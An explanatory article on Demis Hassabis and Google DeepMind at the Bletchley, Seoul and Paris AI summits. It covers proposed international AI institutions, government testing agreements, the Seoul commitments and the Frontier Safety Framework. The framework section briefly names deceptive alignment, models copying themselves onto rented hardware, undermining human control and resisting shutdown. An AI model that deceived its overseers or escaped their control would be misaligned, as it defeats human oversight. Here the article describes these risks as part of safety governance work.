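# Demis Hassabis at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

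## What Hassabis was asking for before the first summit

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Two of its systems made him known outside the field. In 2016 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI research group, Google Brain, and made him chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. He held that post during the first three international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025.

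Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), Pichai and Hassabis told staff on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Publications from earlier in 2026, such as Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), still give his old title. By October, The Irish Times was calling him cofounder and chair in *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

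### Frontier AI, AGI and the summits

The first two summits dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In 2023 these included OpenAI's GPT-4, which could write prose, produce computer code and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. Hassabis's goal throughout his career has been more ambitious: to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. No such system existed in 2023, and he gave only loose estimates of when one might arrive. In May of that year he said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). Two months later, on the technology podcast Decoder, he said he would not be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade.

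The AI summits have no treaty or permanent organisation behind them. A host government convenes each one, sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. Britain hosted the first, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second, and France co-chaired the third with India, which hosted a fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with company executives, academic researchers and civil society groups. The governments usually agree on a declaration at the end.

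A summit declaration is a political statement. Governments do not ratify it like a treaty, so it creates no duty under international law, and no court or inspectorate can hold a country to it. Promises that companies make at a summit are also voluntary, unless a national law requires the same thing. A declaration does put a government's position on the public record, which makes a later reversal more embarrassing, and it can start work that officials continue afterwards. Hassabis wanted more from the process, and in the months before Bletchley he was describing permanent international institutions.

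### How he saw the risk in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that Hassabis had signed. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also named the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is on the list of signatories under the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no remedy, so people with quite different expectations could sign it.

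Five months later Hassabis told the Guardian that he was not in the pessimistic camp. He had largely explained how the two positions fit together in July, when the host of Decoder asked him why he had signed. According to Podchaser's transcript, he said that he did not think the outcome was likely and did not know the timescale, but that it deserved attention because of what such systems might be able to do as they approach AGI. "We're nowhere near that now," he added. He wanted researchers and governments to use the next five or ten years to prepare, so that nobody would be facing these questions for the first time "on the eve of them happening". He cited social media as a warning, saying that its unintended consequences became clear only about 15 years later.

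So Hassabis believed that a catastrophe was possible but some way off, and that preparation could reduce the danger. He also expected very large benefits in medicine, climate and basic science, which is why he thought the technology was worth building. This argument depends heavily on there being enough time, and Hassabis acknowledged that this was uncertain. He said in the same interview that progress might stall until somebody made a new breakthrough, or larger versions of existing systems might be enough without one, and "nobody knows which regime we're in".

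His view of when the danger would begin also shifted a little. In July he said extinction was not a question for the technology of the day, "or even the next few years". In October he told the Guardian that current systems posed no such danger but that the next few generations of models might. AI companies were then releasing new generations every year or so, which makes the second remark more urgent. He may have been talking about different harms. The July answer concerned extinction, whereas IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, an account of the October interview, includes the creation of biological weapons among the dangers he wanted governments to tackle. A model could help someone make such a weapon long before it had every human cognitive ability.

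In July, Hassabis first asked for better tests of whether AI models were safe and reliable. He said on Decoder that researchers had suggested plenty of tests, but that these were still "theoretical and philosophical in nature", and that making them practical would take more than one organisation. He had been talking to governments, mainly the British and American ones but also the EU, and thought that any eventual rules should ideally be international, though he did not know how likely that was given the state of geopolitics. He said he had no answer to whether governments should restrict access to powerful models that anyone can download and modify. He considered open access acceptable for the time being because the models were not yet powerful enough to be very risky.

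### Three institutions, in order

By October, Hassabis wanted governments to start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), then build towards an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and eventually a counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IBTimes UK noted that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, had also recently called for an IPCC-like body.

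Hassabis offered these as comparisons and did not draft charters for them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July, is the closest thing to a detailed version. It draws on the same three precedents, and three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind. Hassabis was not a co-author, so the details below are not his.

The IPCC, which dates from 1988, assesses published research on climate change but does none of its own. Scientists from many countries write the assessments, setting out what the evidence supports and with how much confidence. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The panel cannot set a limit on emissions or order any country to act. Its influence comes from this agreement, because a government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dispute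 the science afterwards.

For AI, Ho and colleagues described a Commission on Frontier AI that would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems and on ways of managing them. They foresaw that politics could influence the commission's work, as it has influenced climate science, and that there was not much science for it to assess. Climate researchers had decades of measurements before anyone asked them for a consensus, whereas in 2023 the study of dangerous capabilities in AI models had barely begun and a few companies held much of the relevant evidence. Despite these problems, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) again takes the IPCC as a blueprint for AI governance.

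CERN, by contrast, is a working laboratory. European governments founded it near Geneva in 1954 and share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them would easily pay for alone. Physicists from around the world run experiments there and publish the results. CERN has no authority over other laboratories.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several things people can mean when they call for a "CERN for AI". One version would only share the cost of a very large computing cluster. Another would train frontier models itself, on the theory that a single well-guarded international project is safer than many competing ones. The counterargument is that parallel efforts innovate faster, in both safety and capability. A third version, a "CERN for AI Safety", would work only on understanding AI systems and controlling their behaviour.

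Hassabis asked for an international safety laboratory, which would leave companies to build frontier models. An international project to train those models could have competed with Google DeepMind or replaced it. Ho and colleagues described a similar body, an AI Safety Project, with leading researchers, computing resources and access to advanced models. They worried that companies might not grant enough access for the research to be useful, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the frontier laboratories, where their work could have more effect.

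Only the IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has inspectors. It helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has less power than its reputation suggests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, explains that the agency verifies and reports, while national regulators keep control of safety at their own plants. Inspectors work within terms that each state has accepted. If they find a violation, enforcement depends on the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action to protect an ally.

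Ho and colleagues described an AI counterpart to the IAEA, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international safety standards, help countries put them into practice and possibly monitor compliance. AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nothing similar exists for the capabilities of an AI model, and that an agency without a reliable way to measure them would copy the IAEA's form but lack the knowledge that makes it work. Ho and colleagues suggested that controls on physical inputs such as specialised chips could make monitoring more feasible, but they still expected adequate monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides.

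Hassabis anticipated much of this, telling the Guardian that none of the analogies applied directly to AI. Later scholarship has mostly agreed with him. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found considerable doubt about an "IAEA for AI", partly because countries do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several of the proposals it covers combine functions from the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and other bodies. Hassabis kept to the CERN and IAEA models, and returned to both in 2025.

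### The argument from climate change

Hassabis argued for acting at once on AI by comparing it with climate change. He said governments had taken too long to coordinate a response to global warming, and the world was now living with the results. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said, as quoted in DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023).

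The slow response to climate change is a persuasive reason for urgency, but a weaker reason for beginning with an IPCC, which already existed for most of the delay Hassabis was complaining about. By 2023 it had been issuing assessments for more than thirty years, and governments had still acted slowly. A scientific panel can remove one excuse for doing nothing, but it cannot settle who should bear the cost of acting, which has been the harder part of climate politics. A full IPCC assessment also takes several years, during which an AI company can release several generations of models. If the danger lay in the next few generations, as Hassabis believed, a panel working at the IPCC's pace might report after they were already in use.

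### Asking for oversight while building the technology

Hassabis made all these requests while leading Google's effort to build the systems they concerned. In the summer of 2023 his staff were working on Gemini, Google's answer to GPT-4, and the company released Gemini five weeks after the Bletchley summit. He told Decoder that current chatbots lacked planning, reasoning and memory, which were vital for reaching AGI, and that his teams were working hard on all three. He was therefore trying to speed up development that, by his own account, would bring the serious risks closer.

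When the interviewer suggested a tension between winning in the market and asking for regulation, Hassabis agreed and called it "a creative tension". Google's phrase for its approach was "bold and responsible", and in the same conversation he described himself as an "incredibly competitive person". In Toronto on 24 October, a week before Bletchley, he urged the industry to follow the scientific method and "not do the typical Silicon Valley thing of moving fast and breaking things", according to the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023). His company was one of the largest working at the frontier, and he complained there that the way companies were advancing it looked "more like the wild west".

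Hassabis probably put the inspection body last for a practical reason: inspectors need something to measure, and he had been saying since July that usable tests did not yet exist. Whatever his motive, Google DeepMind stood to benefit from the order. The first two institutions, a panel that writes assessments and a laboratory that studies safety, would have placed no limits on the company, and only the third might have inspected it. A company that wanted to put off regulation could have proposed the same sequence.

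Hassabis's position inside Google also limited him. TIME observed in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Google has leverage over him because only a handful of companies have the computing power needed to build AGI. When he joined Google, he obtained a pledge that it would never use DeepMind's technology for military or weapons purposes. Ten years later, the pledge was no longer in place, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel.

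## Bletchley Park, November 2023: support for government testing

The British government held the first AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking centre north of London. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives. The government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) attributes most views to unnamed "participants", so it does not show what Hassabis argued in the sessions. He commented publicly that week in one written statement and a few press interviews.

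### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which people could misuse on purpose or which could act against their developers' intentions. The countries were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

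Hassabis described the risks in much the same way in a CNBC interview on 31 October, republished by NBC Chicago as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He listed near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by "bad actors", and the longer-term problem of keeping an AGI under control.

The countries agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. The agreement set no limits on what a company could train or release, and each country could still write its own policies.

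China's invitation had been controversial among American officials and some of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's colleagues. Hassabis supported talking to China, at least about the science. "I think we have to talk to everyone at this stage," he told CNBC. China endorsed the declaration but did not join the testing agreement the next day.

### The testing agreement

On 2 November a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

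They agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Developers would keep running their own tests. Governments would make sure outsiders also evaluated the models, build up their own testing capacity, and share results with other countries when it was safe.

British officials described this in stronger terms than the participants had. Sunak called it a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, and said that nobody should rely on AI companies "to mark their own homework". According to the UK government's summary, the companies committed to allowing pre-deployment testing. But in the testing statement, the participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating, and governments would invest in testing "depending on their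 circumstances".

The statement did not specify how long before release a company should hand over a model, how much access the testers would have, or what should happen if they found something dangerous. A company could refuse a test, or release a model that had done badly in one, without legal penalty.

The statement also gave each government the main role in arranging outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so this role fell more to the US government than to the British one. Other governments remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, but nobody settled which country's testers should see a model first, and that question caused trouble in 2026.

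Participants put off several tougher ideas until later summits. Some wanted to give the voluntary commitments a legal basis. Others suggested requiring developers to prove certain models safe before releasing them, or having governments start testing models during training.

### What Hassabis welcomed, and what was missing

Britain's contribution was the UK AI Safety Institute, created from an existing government taskforce. The institute's first job was to prepare tests for the models that companies expected to release in 2024. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* names Google DeepMind among the institute's partners and includes a statement from Hassabis that also appears in the summit's closing press release.

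Hassabis wrote that AI could help cure diseases and address climate change but would bring new challenges. He said getting it right would take "a collective effort from governments, industry and civil society" to develop "robust safety tests and evaluations". He was "excited to see the UK launch the AI Safety Institute".

The statement is warm but commits Hassabis to very little. He did not promise the institute access to any model or mention regulation. In the same press release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific about the government's role, calling its capacity to "measure and monitor" models critical and endorsing independent evaluations. Hassabis's wording would also allow companies to help design the tests for their own models. There was a good reason for this in 2023, since the companies employed many of the people who knew how to test these systems, but it is in some tension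 with Sunak's remark about homework.

A week before the summit, Hassabis had proposed international bodies modelled on the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA. Of these, the summit's outcome most resembled the IPCC. The countries backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which Yoshua Bengio would lead with advice from a panel of national representatives. Governments did not have to approve its wording, so it was much quicker to produce than an IPCC assessment. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records its publication in the run-up to the Seoul summit, about six months after Bletchley.

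The institute met Hassabis's July request for practical safety tests, but it was a national body with no inspection powers. Countries did not set up the joint laboratory. They promised only to support a research network and explore staff exchanges.

### LeCun's accusation

On the Sunday before the summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI of "massive corporate lobbying". He said they were attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests.

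LeCun argued that governments frightened by company leaders' talk of extinction would respond with rules that only the largest companies could meet. Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would be "regulated out of existence". A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control AI, which he considered a catastrophe in its own right. He believed people could build safe, controllable AI, and he trusted in human creativity, democracy, market forces and product regulation. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he also thought speculation about superintelligence distracted from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

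Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this and denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture. He mainly argued, as he had in July, that governments should prepare before the dangers arrived. By Wednesday he was blunter, and Mint (2023) reported that he called LeCun's criticisms preposterous.

Hassabis and LeCun were partly arguing about different things. Hassabis was defending his motives, whereas much of LeCun's argument would hold even if every executive were sincere, because expensive rules favour companies that can afford to comply. Geoffrey Hinton's answer also addressed only motives. He said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat (Hogg, 2023). That is good evidence of Hinton's sincerity but not of Hassabis's, since Hassabis was still running Google's AI laboratory. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, as one of the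 largest companies releasing open models.

Hassabis and LeCun disagreed mainly about access. Hassabis told CNBC that misuse was a question of "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a user or add a safeguard later, but a developer cannot reliably do either once people have downloaded an open model. LeCun saw openness as protection against a handful of companies controlling the technology.

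Governments at the summit did not introduce the licences or restrictions on open models that LeCun had feared. Participants debated such models, noting that they might pose particular risks but could also help innovation and transparency. The institute planned to test open-source models along with the others. Meta joined the testing agreement, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, welcomed the institute in the same press release as Hassabis.

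Still, LeCun had reason to worry about influence. CNBC reported that DeepMind was "closely informing" the British government's approach before the summit. The proposal to make developers prove that a model was safe before release could also have heavily burdened open-source projects, depending on where governments set the threshold. The summit documents do not record who suggested it or show Hassabis asking for limits on open models.

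The accusation applies more strongly to what Hassabis proposed later. In July 2026 he called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and formal requirements could follow once the tests were shown to work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the lawyers and technical staff for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

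### Google DeepMind and the institute since 2023

Gaps in the testing agreement appeared within months. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to work faster and to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. People close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product, according to China Daily. But the government expected developers "to take any relevant action ahead of launching" where the institute found risks, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

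Google DeepMind confirmed at the time that it was working with the institute. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* cites Google's Gemini Ultra as an example of the unreleased models being tested. But outsiders could learn little about the findings. The first technical results the institute published, in May 2024, came from tests of models that were already public.

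By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, and officials said Google was among the companies that had come forward, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. The government had promised legislation to underpin the institute's powers. A year later, in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), which used the institute's new name, Google DeepMind's William Isaac and Owen Larter wrote that the company had worked with the institute since its creation "to test our most capable models". They did not say how many of those tests came before release. In August 2025 British lawmakers had accused the company of a breach of trust over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, as Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

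Isaac and Larter were announcing a wider partnership, which Hassabis had signed for the company. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promised the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and more information about their capabilities and risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It sets no timetable for access and does not specify access before release.

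The partnership added joint research, which had been mostly an aspiration at Bletchley. One project concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. If that text reflects how the model reached its answer, people may be able to spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Another project studies how AI could affect the labour market. This partnership between one company and one government is a modest version of the collaboration Hassabis wanted in 2023.

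Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud would also explore a "Gemini for Government" service for British departments, and DeepMind would try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The institute is part of the department that signed the memorandum, so the department is now both testing Google's models and helping to bring them into public services. The two sides wrote that the arrangement would give Google no advantage or disadvantage in government purchasing.

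In September 2026 the White House disrupted the voluntary system by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them, "because they're American companies", an official told Politico. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration dropped the request after 17 days.

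It is unclear whether Google DeepMind withheld anything. Early reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, included Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. The company's London headquarters might not protect it from a similar request, because the 2025 memorandum names Google LLC of Mountain View, California. In November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to demand a model from any developer, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that changing this would take legislation.

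## Seoul, May 2024: the safety commitments and how Google DeepMind kept them

The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, was smaller than the one at Bletchley. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second.

### Hassabis at the leaders' session

Hassabis took part in the video session. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* lists him among the company representatives, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. He does not seem to have travelled to Seoul. Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026) reports that his trip in April 2026 was his first to Korea in ten years.

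No remark by Hassabis from the summit is on record. He may well have spoken, since company representatives used the session to present the safety measures they had taken since Bletchley, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. But Daum News' *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes only the heads of Samsung and Naver. In the executives' comments published in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Google DeepMind's came from Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance. The positions below are therefore the company's, though Hassabis was responsible for them as chief executive.

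### What the company asked for

The day before the summit opened, Lue (2024) set out the company's hopes for it in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*. Lue wanted the meetings to keep "a unique focus on frontier safety" so that they would not duplicate other international efforts. But South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and French officials were telling CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at the next summit, in Paris.

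Lue also hoped that Bengio's scientific report would eventually get "a more permanent status", loosely modelled on the IPCC, as Hassabis had proposed in October 2023. Lue did not mention counterparts to CERN or the IAEA.

Lue's most practical suggestion was that governments, companies and researchers agree on a roadmap for standardising evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. He warned against a "patchwork" of national testing rules that overlapped or conflicted. Common tests would make results easier to compare and spare Google from having to satisfy each government separately. At the summit, ten countries and the EU made some progress on this by signing a statement of intent for their AI safety institutes to cooperate as a network.

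### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On the first day, the two host governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

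AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Five come under the first, that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". Each company promised to assess its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen those thresholds, and give examples. It would describe its safeguards and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed a threshold. It would also keep investing in its ability to do all this.

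The strongest promise is in paragraph IV. If a company cannot bring the risk below its threshold, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Bengio welcomed this in particular.

The second outcome is accountability, for which companies promised to assign people and resources to the work. The third is transparency. Companies promised to tell the public how they are carrying out the other promises and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company may hold back information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should share more with its home government as appropriate.

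Only one promise had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, by the Paris summit.

The companies described these commitments as voluntary. They did not create a body to check their work or agree on a penalty for breaking a promise. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them, so even the promise to stop depends on the company's own judgment. Bengio said in the UK government press release that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for national regulation.

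### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind had published its framework on 17 May, four days before the summit. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the third frontier company to adopt one. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the dangers the framework covered as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025.

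The framework is built around critical capability levels. To set one, staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need to do so. They run "early warning evaluations" to measure how close each model is to that level. If a model gets close, the company plans safeguards before it reaches that level.

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework had seven critical levels, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A model would reach the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The company planned to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and after every three months of fine-tuning. These details come from a post titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak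 and unambitious*.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, sets a critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Staff test the model on attack scenarios they have identified. They try to give it suitable software tools and extra computing power, because users will often build a more capable system around a model.

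The company sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, usually involving new safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may instead adjust the alert threshold.

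At the critical level, the company has to guard against theft as well as misuse. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could remove its safeguards. For cyber capabilities, the framework recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as criminals. Hostile governments might also want such a model, but Google DeepMind considers stronger security "likely not warranted" because defenders could adapt and the extra protection would slow innovation.

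To prevent misuse through its own services, the company can monitor accounts, verify users, fix jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and train the model to refuse requests. Staff then test these measures and write a safety case, an argument that the measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the company releases the model to the public. After release, the company watches for incidents and may revise its safeguards.

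Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times:

- **Version 2.0, 4 February 2025.** Published the week before the Paris summit, this version dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly working against its overseers. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises the measures for detecting it.
- **Version 3.0, 22 September 2025.** The company added a critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the new tests included studies with human participants.
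- **Version 3.1, 17 April 2026.** The company added "tracked capability levels" for significant harm that falls short of severe. One covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings that staff cannot rule out their seriously undermining human control. This version also raised the recommended security for several critical levels.

### The framework against the commitments

Google DeepMind easily met the Paris deadline. It had a framework before it made the commitments, and a second version before the Paris summit opened. Even in version 3.1, the framework meets some of the commitments better than others.

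| Seoul commitment | Version 3.1 of the framework |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment | A full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with government input as appropriate | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research, but no account of any government's input |
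| III. Explain the safeguards | A recommended security level for each critical level and a procedure for choosing other safeguards |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy if the risk stays above the threshold | No external release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk, but no equally plain promise to stop development |
| V. Keep improving | A review at least once a year |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | One paragraph on governance, which names no committee or official |
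| VII. Be transparent with the public and governments | An aim to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but no timetable for publishing test results |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | General references to outside experts and governments, without names |

The most important difference concerns paragraph IV, in which the companies promised to keep risk below thresholds they had defined in advance. Under version 3.1, when a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can take account of what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little danger. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one release, but it allows a careless company to lower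 the standard for everyone else.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. It recommends very strong security for a model that could, at a similar cost, do the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, but stresses that the whole field must take this on. This is a good argument for the international rules Hassabis has called for, but it also gives the company a reason to do less until such rules exist.

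The outside review found version 3.1 better than its predecessor, especially because of the tracked levels and tighter security. It also called the governance section "thin" and noted that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro tested the promises about transparency. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and within days offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests.

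On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was experimental. She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production. Six days later Google had still not published one, and a spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model (Fortune, 2025).

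The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave results for specific tests. According to TIME, these showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The new card mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. A longer technical report followed in late June. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by campaigners who want to halt the development of more powerful AI, notes that none of the reports up to June stated whether a government had tested the model.

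On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). About 60 parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and it now lists 63 from legislatures across the UK. They accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" and demanded that it treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports, and state for each release who had tested the model and when.

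Neither Fortune nor TIME reported a response from Hassabis himself, but a company spokesperson said that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson added that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of the development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March, though the spokesperson's statement could easily be read to mean that the institute had tested the model before release. The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its outside testers.

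#### Did Google break its word?

The campaigners' case is weakest on paragraph I, the promise to assess risks before deployment. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The companies agreed that they "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which does not oblige them to get one first. The Seoul text mentions a company's home government, defined by where its headquarters are, which for Google is the United States. It does not single out the British institute, and the expectation of British testing came mainly from Bletchley.

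The late model card is harder to excuse, but it does not clearly violate the wording of the commitments either. The companies promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, but they set no deadline. Still, a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and the public had already been using this one for 34 days when Google published detailed results.

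The main problem was Paragraph VIII, in which Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models. If no government was involved, Google could have complied by saying so. Instead it left a direct question unanswered in April and did not give a clear answer until the end of August. On an ordinary reading, Google broke this promise for about five months and then largely made good on it under pressure, although a lawyer might argue that the paragraph sets no deadline and does not require an explanation for each model.

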